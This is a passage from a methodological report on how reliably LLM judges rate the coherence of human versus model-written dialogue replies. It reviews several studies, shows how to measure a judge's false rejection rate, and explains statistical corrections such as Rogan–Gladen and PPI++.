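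Alpaca's results show more clearly what the examples taught, because LLaMA-2-7B had no earlier training in following instructions, so part of its gain must come from learning to do the task at all. Alpaca improved only on single replies, and its correlation with coherence ratings for whole conversations barely changed, from .336 to .339. Zhang and colleagues focus on correlations, so their results don't show whether the fine-tuned judges rejected fewer good human replies or just caught more bad ones.

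### Learning from another judge's verdicts

A researcher can also keep the replies as they are and train a judge on grades from a stronger model, called the teacher. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had GPT-4 grade more than 120,000 turns from the model-written SODA conversations. GPT-4 listed any faults and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

SODA-EVAL has separate labels for coherence and engagement, where poor engagement means lacking a behaviour or emotion that the situation calls for. GPT-4 marked coherence faults in 6.9% of turns and engagement faults in 6.5%. The great majority of the engagement faults were unhelpful or non-specific replies such as "ok" and "sure". This separation improves on GenResCoh, but the judges were fine-tuned to predict the overall score, which either kind of fault can lower.

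GPT-4, the teacher, also made mistakes. Three annotators checked each of 200 GPT-4 assessments and on average considered 86% correct. Most of the errors were reports of faults that did not exist. By majority vote, the annotators rejected 10 of its 43 reports of incoherence. They did not check the engagement faults, which the researchers treated as subjective. Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that models like GPT-4 tend to prefer helpful, wordy replies, and people might accept some of the replies it marked down for engagement.

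Judges trained on these grades learned to imitate GPT-4 much better than they learned to agree with people. The table shows rank correlations for overall quality before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | With GPT-4's scores on SODA-EVAL | With people's scores on FED |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | .30 → .59 | .45 → .49 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | .23 → .49 | .32 → .38 |
| Llama-3-8B | .30 → .52 | .50 → .45 |

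FED's older chatbots and different rating instructions probably explain some of the gap. But a judge trained to match another model's preferences will also learn the ones people don't share, and more training examples of the same kind won't correct them.

Human grades would avoid this if people give them independently. In another part of the study, five annotators rated 100 replies, then saw the faults GPT-4 had found and could change their ratings. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's scores rose from .73 to .82, and most of the changes lowered the rating. Seeing GPT-4's list may have helped the annotators notice real faults they had missed. It could equally have persuaded them to adopt GPT-4's objections, in which case a judge trained on the revised ratings would learn those objections as if they were independent human judgments.

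Recent work with human grades mostly leaves out human replies. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which calibrates a judge to people's ratings, collected 741 assessments from 24 raters, but GPT-3.5 had generated all 250 conversations. *DialFork* (2026) compared 13 candidate judges with human annotators, selected Qwen3.6-35B, and used human judgments to calibrate it. This judge ranked a correct conversation above one with a procedural error 96% of the time, but procedural errors are easier to define than incoherence in casual talk.

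Recent models can still differ from people in how they grade human dialogue. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 50 DailyDialog samples that people had also annotated. Even after extensive work on the prompt, its scores correlated with the human annotations at only .34 for intentionality and .35 for style. Neither quality is coherence, but these correlations are modest for a strong model grading ordinary human conversation.

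Suitable training data is also scarce. According to *DRE* (2025), DailyDialog++ is the only available dataset with several human-annotated replies to each context. Two other datasets lacked such replies, so the researchers used GPT-4 to write replies for them.

### An experiment to test the remedy

A proper test would fine-tune the same model on several training sets of equal size that differ only in their replies and labels:

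| Training set | Good replies | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Model-written | Model-written |
| Proposed remedy | Half model-written, half from DailyDialog++ | Model-written |
| Balanced | Half model-written, half from DailyDialog++ | Half model-written, half from DailyDialog++ |
| Balanced, with unhelpful turns | As in the balanced set, but with real unhelpful and indirect turns that raters accept | As in the balanced set |
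| Relabelled | Model-written | Model-written, without those that raters accept |

If the proposed remedy makes the judge reject fewer coherent human replies but also accept more incoherent ones, the judge has probably learned to recognise human style. The balanced set should prevent this. If real unhelpful turns improve the judge further, that would mean DailyDialog++ lacks the content that matters. If the relabelled set works as well as the others, the problem is labels like the one on the driver's reply, and researchers could correct them without collecting human replies.

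The same model should write the explanations for every set, and each training run needs to be repeated several times because results vary by chance. The test replies must not come from DailyDialog, since GenResCoh and DailyDialog++ both take contexts from it. Mendonça and colleagues had to remove a fifth of the test conversations in the multilingual version because they overlapped with the training and validation data.

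The test should use only replies written by people, with both helpful and unhelpful ones among those that raters accept as coherent and those they reject. Without incoherent human replies, the test couldn't detect a judge that accepts everything. The Switchboard Coherence corpus could supply many of these turns, though someone would have to add helpfulness ratings. Simulated users would be a poor substitute. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça and colleagues had another language model judge the simulated users' turns during generation, and such a judge might filter out the kinds of replies that LLM judges wrongly mark as incoherent.

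A judge can reduce false rejections simply by accepting more replies, so the comparison should hold false acceptances constant. The researcher could use the probability of "Yes" as a score and set each judge's cut-off so that it accepts 10% of the incoherent replies. The researcher would then compare the share of acceptable, unhelpful replies that each judge rejects. By a standard calculation, about 250 such replies per judge would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 25% to 15%. FED has only about 120 human turns of all kinds, so it is too small for this.

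The same test should include the untuned model. If it rejects as many unhelpful replies as the judge trained on the original set, and training on none of the other sets reduces these rejections, the preference for helpful replies probably comes from the model's earlier training as a chatbot. Adding some human replies during fine-tuning would then not be enough to change it.

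## Whether different judge models make the same error

In 2024, Mendonça and colleagues saw similar mistakes from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen and concluded that many judges share the error. Their conclusion could mean that every judge rejects some human replies that people accept, that judges reject the same kinds of reply, or that they reject the same individual replies. The difference matters because a second judge can correct a false rejection only if it accepts the reply.

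### Three senses in which an error can be shared

To show that every judge makes the error, researchers need a confusion matrix for each judge that covers only human replies. They also need to compare error rates, because almost any judge will reject at least one acceptable reply in a large enough sample. In Zhao and colleagues' test on DailyDialog++, all four judges rejected some good human-written replies, but GPT-3.5 did so about five times as often as the small judge trained on the dataset.

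To show that judges reject the same kinds of reply, researchers also have to sort the replies by kind and compare the rejection rates. A judge that rejects 40% of evasive replies but only 5% of direct ones is penalising evasion, while one that rejects 40% of both is harsh in general. If several judges reject evasive replies much more often than direct ones, they share a bias, even if some are much stricter overall than others.

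To show that judges reject the same individual replies, researchers need every judge's verdict on every reply. They also need to know how many rejections two judges would have in common by chance. Suppose that raters accept 200 human replies and that judges A and B each reject 40 of them. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, they would both reject about 40 × 40 / 200, or 8. If they both reject 16, the overlap is twice what chance would produce. Researchers often express this as a correlation between the two judges' errors, called phi:

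φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the shares that each judge rejects and p_AB is the share that both reject. Here φ is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.25. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical errors.

A shared bias against one kind of reply can produce this overlap by itself. Suppose that 40 of the 200 replies are unhelpful, and that each judge rejects 60% of those and 10% of the rest. If the verdicts are otherwise unrelated, both judges will reject about 16 of the same replies (40 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 160 × 0.1 × 0.1). An overlap of 30 would mean that they also tend to misjudge the same individual replies, perhaps because those contain a joke that both take literally.

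People also disagree about some replies. If two judges reject a reply that three out of five raters accepted, they agree with the other two raters, so this is weak evidence that the judges share an error. The evidence is stronger if the judges also tend to reject the same replies among those that every rater accepted.

### What four judges flagged in meetings and debates

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of judges on real human conversation in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. Their test, CoCoEval, examines whether conversations simulated by language models are as messy as real ones. They took 300 stretches of 30 turns from recorded debates and from business, academic and government meetings, then had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue the conversations from the same starting points.

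The main judge was o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It scored each stretch of conversation out of 10 for collaborativeness and for consistency, which includes following logically from earlier turns. Human conversation averaged 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. The researchers also tried eight set-ups in which a model got plain instructions to write human-like conversation. The set-ups varied the model and the number of turns it wrote at once. Seven of the eight averaged above 9 on both scores.

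This gap may not be a bias against human speech, because people in meetings do interrupt, misunderstand one another and leave questions unanswered. Five doctoral students in language technology scored 54 of the conversations under the same instructions, without knowing which were human. For consistency, o4-mini's scores correlated with theirs at 0.55, while one student's scores correlated with the other students' average at 0.52. For collaborativeness, the figures were 0.59 and 0.44.

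o4-mini ranked conversations about as well as a person did, but it may still have scored them more harshly than the students. The students could have ranked human conversations below simulated ones, as o4-mini did, while giving the human ones well over 5.

Kamoi and colleagues also had the students and four judges count the turns that showed each of ten behaviours. The sample contained 1,080 turns from 36 conversations, some human and some written by GPT-4.1. The judges were o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) at two settings, Instant and High. The High setting does more reasoning. The figures for people are averages over the five students.

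| Behaviour | People | o4-mini | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 High | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-answering (evading a question) | 16.8 | 38 | 17 | 15 | 43 |
| Unclear intent | 9.8 | 42 | 6 | 18 | 23 |
| Off topic | 11.6 | 15 | 1 | 8 | 29 |
| Redundant information | 10.4 | 12 | 66 | 79 | 48 |
| Repetition | 18.4 | 23 | 91 | 72 | 72 |
| Logical contradiction | 6.0 | 4 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
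| Misunderstanding | 4.6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 2.4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Persistent disagreement | 4.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Interruption | 33.4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 22 |

All four judges reported more problems in total than people did, but different models over-reported different problems. o4-mini flagged unclear intent four times as often as people and under-answering more than twice as often, but flagged redundancy and repetition about as often as they did. GPT-5.1 showed almost the opposite pattern at both of its settings, matching people on under-answering but flagging redundancy and repetition roughly four to eight times as often. Claude Opus 4 flagged nearly everything more often than people did and was the only judge to report much persistent disagreement.

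GPT-5.1 did not over-report under-answering, which suggests that the judges do not share a strong bias against unhelpful replies. Choosing a different judge would therefore change which human habits are penalised. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 would be more likely to mark down a speaker who dodges a question, while GPT-5.1 would be more likely to mark down one who repeats what a colleague has just said.

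The judges largely agreed about which conversations contained the most evasion. Their counts of under-answering in each conversation correlated with people's counts at 0.53 to 0.66, while one student's counts correlated with the other students' at only 0.36. The judges apparently detected much the same thing and differed partly in how strictly they applied the label.

These counts record specific faults, not whether a judge found the reply coherent. This report treats under-answering as a lack of helpfulness and going off topic as a lack of relevance. Logical contradiction is the clearest coherence fault in the list, and the judges differed less on it. GPT-5.1 reported at least twice as many contradictions as people did, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 were close to the human count. A judge that over-reports evasion would wrongly mark evasive replies as incoherent only if its rubric, or its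 own standard of coherence, required an answer.

The sample also mixes human and simulated turns. In the main test, o4-mini found 1.24 cases of under-answering and 1.35 of unclear intent per human stretch, but almost none when GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns at once, as it did for this sample. So most of o4-mini's flags for those two behaviours probably fell on human turns. There are no such figures for the other judges. GPT-5.1 reported redundancy often, and many of those flags could have fallen on GPT-4.1's turns.

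In one excerpt, from a meeting about a new remote control, a designer is asked about a chip and replies, "Well, I'm not very sure. Maybe that's a different one." o4-mini flagged this as under-answering, although it is an honest answer from someone who doesn't know, like the flatmate's answer about the bus.

Later, a colleague says carpets on a wall might interfere with the signal, and the designer agrees that all the light gets absorbed. When the colleague says they should consider wall surfaces, the designer answers, "Yes, because the walls reflect the infrared light." o4-mini flagged a logical contradiction, but most readers would understand that carpet absorbs the light and bare walls reflect it. The error resembles ECoh's on the joke about code refactoring, where the judge also treated two compatible remarks as conflicting. The excerpt doesn't include the students' verdicts, though, so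 it doesn't show whether people would accept the turn.

Rough wording is unlikely to explain these flags. Kamoi and colleagues had used o4-mini to remove fillers, false starts and needless repetition from the transcripts of the business and academic meetings, so the designer's turns read more smoothly than they sounded.

Kamoi and colleagues report only totals and correlations for the four judges, so the published comparison doesn't show whether they flagged the same turns, even though each judge had to explain which turns it counted. o4-mini's 38 cases of under-answering and Claude Opus 4's 43 could be almost the same turns or mostly different ones.

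Judges also differ in strictness when they score whole conversations. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated their own conversations afterwards. Four open models (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Qwen3.5-27B) scored how successful each conversation was. The models used the scale differently, and Qwen2.5 consistently scored lower than the speakers had.

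Yet Qwen2.5, reading transcripts, scored a very successful conversation above a very unsuccessful one 94% of the time. Its scores were low mainly because it was strict, and a strict judge can still tell good conversations from bad ones. The test is limited evidence about coherence, because strangers can enjoy a conversation that makes little sense in a transcript. Even the best judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the speakers' ratings.

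### Judges that agree with people about human writing

Some evidence suggests that LLM judges do not have a general problem with human writing. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven models with human annotators on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets. The models' judgments matched the annotators' more closely on human-written items than on machine-generated ones. The models, all from 2023 or 2024, were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, two sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Mixtral, Mistral 7B, Command R, Command R+, OLMo and Starling-7B.

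The two groups of items involve different tasks, which weakens the comparison. Judges of human-written text often had to decide whether it was grammatical or offensive, while the machine-generated text included translations and summaries. The questions about human-written text may therefore have been easier.

Two of the datasets are more relevant because they consist of dialogue. One uses Switchboard telephone calls, and raters score from 1 to 5 how plausible it is that the last turn belongs to the conversation. The other uses DailyDialog. The table gives the correlations with human ratings for the six models that nearly always returned a valid answer. The bottom row is an estimate of how closely a single rater matches the combined ratings.

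| Judge | Switchboard | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Command R+ | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| One person | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Most of these correlations are higher than any that Mendonça and colleagues found on FED, where GPT-4 did best at 0.51, but the material here may be easier. In one Switchboard item, a speaker says they made it through four years of college playing ball, and the candidate reply is "I also like The Cosby Show". A judge can reach a high correlation by spotting mismatches like this and still reject many indirect replies that fit.

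A judge's agreement with people also depends on which quality it is grading. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.5's scores on DailyDialog samples correlated with human scores at above 0.5 for completeness of information and about 0.35 for intentionality and style. It was evidently better at grading the information in a turn than the speaker's intention, which a judge has to work out when a reply is indirect.

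*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* provides a clearer counterexample, since people and a judge both preferred the human lines. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a negotiation training simulation in which a user talks to a virtual character. The company that made the simulation had scripted the character's lines, and the researchers had a fine-tuned Llama 3 model write an alternative for each of 23 turns.

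Thirty-eight participants each saw about half the turns and chose the reply that fitted better. On 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half of those who saw the turn chose the model's reply. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, chose between each pair of replies 50 times, and its preferences correlated with the participants' at 0.66. It also preferred the scripted lines in three more simulations, of motivational interviewing, selling and consulting.

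Lu and colleagues also had judges rate each line separately, without examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality correlated with people's at 0.63 for the scripted lines and at zero for the model-written lines. The pattern was reversed for Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of naturalness, which correlated with people's at −0.18 for the scripted lines and 0.30 for the model-written lines. If each figure rests on 23 turns, both Llama results could easily be chance. Gemini's results differ by more than chance would readily explain, so at least one judge's ratings matched people's better on human writing than on a model's.

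These lines were very different from casual conversation. They came from what the company considers the best route through the simulation, and two of its designers told the researchers they regard a defensive or uncooperative tone as a flaw. So the study doesn't test how judges treat evasive answers or jokes.

### Errors on the same items

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much judges' errors fall on the same items. Its nine judges chose among labels that included "contradiction", which is a different task from accepting or rejecting a reply. The correlation (φ) between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one.

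Contradiction was the correct label for only 16.5% of items, but false reports of contradiction made up about half of the mistakes on the items that all nine judges got wrong. If judges also tend to report false contradictions when they grade dialogue, several of them could find the same nonexistent contradiction in a joke.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for errors that judges share when rating dialogue itself, using some of the same FED turns as the ECoh study. They compared LLM judges with *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In September 2026 they ran one decision model, Jev, and three fast, cheap LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In October they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, and a more expensive judge from each of the three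 LLM vendors (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

Their sample from FED contained 75 turns, of which people had produced 25, Meena 24 and Mitsuku 26. The judges rated each turn on eight qualities, seven of them on a three-level scale. Agreement on those seven, measured by a weighted kappa, was:

| Comparison | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Jev and the three cheap LLM judges with one another | 0.57 |
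| The same four judges with the human ratings | 0.39 |
| One human rater with the others | 0.36 |

In Samanta and colleagues' group chats, judges also agreed with one another more than with people, and the kappas between judges averaged 0.68. This could happen even if the judges don't make the same errors, because human ratings of single turns vary a good deal from rater to rater, which lowers every judge's agreement with them. On FED, the judges matched the human ratings about as well as an individual rater did.

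On average, all of these judges also rated the turns lower than people did. The gap ranged from 0.15 of a level for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.37 for Jev, and was 0.49 for the Decider. Much of the gap came from ratings of how interesting a turn was, so the judges may not all be stricter than people about relevance, which Mendonça and colleagues used as the human standard for coherence on FED.

Rao and Callison-Burch then tested whether Jev and the LLM judges make errors on the same items, allowing for general strictness. Whenever Jev gave a wrong rating, they checked how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong rating. They compared this with how often each LLM judge made that mistake on other items with the same criterion and correct answer. If a judge were merely strict, the two rates would be similar.

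The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors more often than this comparison predicts on all seven test sets with graded ratings. On six of them, including all four sets of dialogue, the excess was between 19 and 34 percentage points. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the cheap LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, when about 50% would be expected. The larger, more expensive judges did little better, repeating 95% of these errors.

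Human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident errors that had ratings from several people. On these items, the judge models may have agreed on a defensible reading that most raters didn't share.

Misleading written reasons or a badly worded system prompt can't be the whole cause, because Jev writes no reasons and wasn't given the LLM judges' main instructions, yet it made many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest overly literal reading, similar training, a reluctance to give top marks and unstated habits among the human raters as possible causes, but their data can't show which of these are responsible. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, which found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

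On understandability, the quality closest to coherence, the judges made the opposite error and accepted replies that people had rejected. They judged whether each of 72 replies to TopicalChat conversations was understandable given the earlier turns. People accepted 68% of the replies, while Jev accepted 90% and the Decider 97%. None of the September judges rejected more than about a third of the 23 replies that people had rejected. In one of these replies, the speaker says they don't watch a programme, then adds "but i do n't really watch it", where the "but" makes little sense. Two of three raters rejected the reply, while Jev and all three LLM judges accepted it.

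The judges can therefore share false acceptances as well as false rejections. For this question, they were instructed to ignore whether a reply was on topic or well formed, which probably contributed to the false acceptances. Evidently, judges that are strict about how interesting a reply is can be lenient about whether it makes sense when the rubric defines making sense narrowly.

Two judges may also agree closely because they share an origin. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, from October 2026, used two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, to grade spoken conversations between models. Their average scores differed by only 0.04, and they ranked the speaking models in the same order. On whether a speaker had kept to its role, the five human experts answered "partly" 40% less often than Opus 5 did. If the researchers had checked Opus 5 only against Sonnet 5, its scores would have looked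 more reliable than they do when compared with the experts' answers.

No published study appears to report a false rejection rate on human replies for any judge released in 2026, or whether such judges reject the same replies. Rao and Callison-Burch have released every judge's verdicts, so someone could check the 25 human turns from FED without running a model. However, the sample is very small. Even if raters had accepted all 25 turns and two judges each rejected five, the judges would share one rejection on average by chance, and would share three or more about 4% of the time.

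## Detecting and correcting the error in practice

Current judges have no published false rejection rate, so anyone who uses a judge to grade human conversation has to measure the rate themselves. The harm the error does depends on how the verdict is used.

### Where false rejections do damage

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models playing customers or patients, and need to know how closely the simulated users resemble real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants. The simulated users were too cooperative, which made the chatbots look more successful than they were with people. A judge that marks down uncooperative human turns could miss this fault and even rank the least realistic simulator highest.

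The result of comparing real and simulated users can depend on the choice of judge. *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu et al., 2026) showed judges two conversations, one with a real user and one with a user played by GPT-4o, and asked which user sounded more human. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the simulated user more often than the real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet chose it about half the time or less.

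A resemblance between judge and simulator may explain part of this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked 39 models' answers to exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

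Researchers also use judges to select conversations for training and testing. *DICE-BENCH* (2025), a test of how models use software tools, used GPT-4o to rate each dialogue for coherence and five other qualities as the first stage of filtering. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) dropped any training dialogue that failed even one of a judge's criteria. Language models wrote the dialogues in both cases.

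The same method could discard much human conversation. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good turns, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one turn in 46% of good 12-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹²). The remaining conversations would be unusually direct and helpful, and a model trained on them would learn that people talk that way.

LLM judges can also grade professionals. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), LLM judges and three experts with psychiatric training rated responses from nine models and one human across 1,000 conversations. An employer who used an LLM judge to grade staff could penalise a counsellor for a short or indirect reply that the patient understood.

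*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) provides a documented case of a judge underrating human conversation. Human experts and DeepSeek-v2 each scored 50 real doctor–patient dialogues and 50 synthetic ones on several qualities. The table gives the range of average scores, apparently out of 10:

| Graders | Real dialogues | Synthetic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 9.67–10 | 7.51–8.49 |
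| DeepSeek-v2 | 8.78–9.18 | 8.40–9.06 |

The judge's highest average for the real dialogues was below the experts' lowest. It also scored the synthetic dialogues higher than the experts did, so the gap between real and synthetic shrank from as much as two points to less than 0.4. A clinic that relied on this judge would conclude that the synthetic consultations were nearly as good as the real ones. The scores measure general quality, though, so they don't show that the judge found the real dialogues incoherent.

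A low score for a human isn't always the judge's mistake. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts compared ten responses by GPT-5.2 with a human therapist's and gave the model an average overall score of 5.30, against 3.52 for the therapist. An LLM judge ranked them the same way, although it inflated the scores. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated Gemini's answers above those of human therapists on all six qualities. Without human ratings of the same replies, a researcher can't tell whether a low score is due to the judge's bias or to weak replies.

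### Measuring the false rejection rate

A suitable test compares the judge's errors on human and model replies, and deliberately includes the kinds of reply that are likely to cause trouble:

1. Write a definition of coherence for both the raters and the judge, and leave helpfulness out of it.
2. Collect human replies from the kind of conversation that the judge will grade, and have a model reply to the same contexts. Include plenty of replies that don't answer the question, answer it indirectly or change the subject.
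3. Ask at least three people, and preferably five, to rate each reply for coherence without telling them who wrote it. Have them rate relevance and helpfulness separately, so that you can sort the replies by kind.
4. Give the judge the context that the raters saw, and use the same neutral label, such as "Speaker B", for human and model replies.
5. Take the replies that the raters accepted, and calculate the share that the judge rejects. Do this separately for human and model replies, and for each kind of reply.
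6. Calculate the share of rejected replies that the judge accepts, so that a judge can't pass the test by accepting everything.

Suppose a test with 100 accepted replies in each group gives these invented results:

| Kind of accepted reply | Human replies that the judge rejects | Model replies that the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 10 | 5 |
| Unhelpful, indirect or off-topic replies | 60 | 50 |

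This judge clearly penalises the second kind of reply, whoever wrote it. Within each kind, it also rejects slightly more human replies than model replies, but with 100 replies per group those differences could be due to chance. If people give many unhelpful or indirect replies and the model gives almost none, the judge will still reject far more of the human turns overall.

Choi and colleagues recommend checking that a judge's ratings stay much the same after trivial changes to the prompt, such as a typo, before comparing the judge with people. They treat a prompt with a new structure as a new measuring instrument, which needs its own check. A false rejection rate therefore applies only to the judge and prompt used to measure it.

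Hathidara and colleagues add another check, in which the judge compares a human conversation with an identical copy. If the task is to choose the more human of the two, neither copy should win more often, so the check can expose a preference for whichever conversation comes first. It doesn't replace a test against human ratings, because both copies have the same style and a bias against human style wouldn't show up.

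### Correcting a speaker's average score

Once a researcher knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra can correct the average score it gives a speaker. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *p* is the true share of the speaker's replies that are coherent, according to human raters.
- *q* is the share that the judge marks coherent.
- *se* (sensitivity) is the share of coherent replies that the judge accepts, or 1 minus the false rejection rate.
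- *sp* (specificity) is the share of incoherent replies that the judge rejects, or 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

The judge's acceptances consist of coherent replies that it rightly accepts and incoherent ones that it wrongly accepts:

q = p × se + (1 − p) × (1 − sp).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives

q = p × (se + sp − 1) + 1 − sp,

and solving for p gives

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1).

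Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Suppose a person and a model are both coherent in 90% of their replies, but the judge is strict with the person and lenient with the model:

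| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| True share, p | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, se | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Specificity, sp | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Judge's score, q | 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 54.5% | 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5% |
| Corrected score | 0.495 / 0.55 = 90% | 0.405 / 0.45 = 90% |

The model appears far more coherent than the humans in the raw scores, but the two are equal after the correction. The error rates are invented but realistic for older judges. GPT-3.5 was about this strict with the good human replies in DailyDialog++, and GPT-4 was even more lenient with the incoherent SODA conversations.

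The denominator, se + sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the raters', in which case the formula is undefined. A small J makes the correction unreliable because dividing by it magnifies any error in the other figures. The confusion matrices for FED give a J of 0.40 for ECoh-1.8B-en, 0.50 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.37 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

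#### Sampling error

In practice, researchers have to estimate se and sp from a limited number of replies that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of replies that the judge grades, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled replies that raters accepted and rejected.

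If the judge grades 1,000 replies by each speaker, and raters have labelled 100 coherent and 100 incoherent replies from each, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points for the person and 10 for the model. The difference between them has a margin of about 19 points, so this test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate for the person comes from the estimate of sensitivity. Labelling 500 coherent human replies instead of 100 would cut the person's margin of error to about 9 points, while labelling additional incoherent ones would barely change it. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot set of about ten replies of each type, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two types.

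Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected score in that example is 0%, and the interval can't extend below zero, so most tests of human conversation would need more labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct the shares of similar pairs among more than 65,000 pairs, and set any negative corrected share to zero. They obtained intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates.

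#### Separate error rates for each speaker

To save money, a researcher might estimate a single sensitivity and specificity from human and model replies together. In the example above, with equal numbers of each, these would be 0.775 and 0.725. The formula would then give 54% for the person and an impossible 126% for the model, doubling the false gap between them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the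 interval ran from about −64 to +53 points.

Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the average of the human labels for a speaker and adjusts it according to how the judge's acceptance rate differs between the labelled replies and the full set:

corrected score = human average + λ × (judge's rate on the full set − judge's rate on the labelled replies).

PPI++ sets λ, the weight on the judge's verdicts, to reduce the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes-or-no verdicts.

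Fiedler recommends reporting se, sp and J with their intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between speakers. Switching to the formula that gives the most favourable answer doesn't solve the problem.

#### Changes of domain

The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the new conversations contain a different share of coherent replies, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not for human conversation. The judge in the invented test accepted 90% of direct human answers and 40% of the other acceptable human replies. Its sensitivity would be 0.85 in customer-service calls if 10% of the acceptable replies there were not direct answers, and 0.60 in casual chat if 60% were not.

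If researchers used the customer-service figure to correct the person's score in casual chat, they would get 0.495 / 0.80, or 62%, when the true share is 90%. They therefore need labelled replies from each type of conversation, or at least error rates for each kind of reply and a good estimate of how common each kind is.

Even an accurate correction applies only to an average. It can show that 90% of a counsellor's replies were coherent, but not which of the rejected replies were coherent, so it can't stop a filter from wrongly discarding a particular conversation.

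### Panels of judges

A panel can change individual verdicts. Suppose three judges each wrongly reject 30% of good replies and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, at least two will reject the same good reply with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216,

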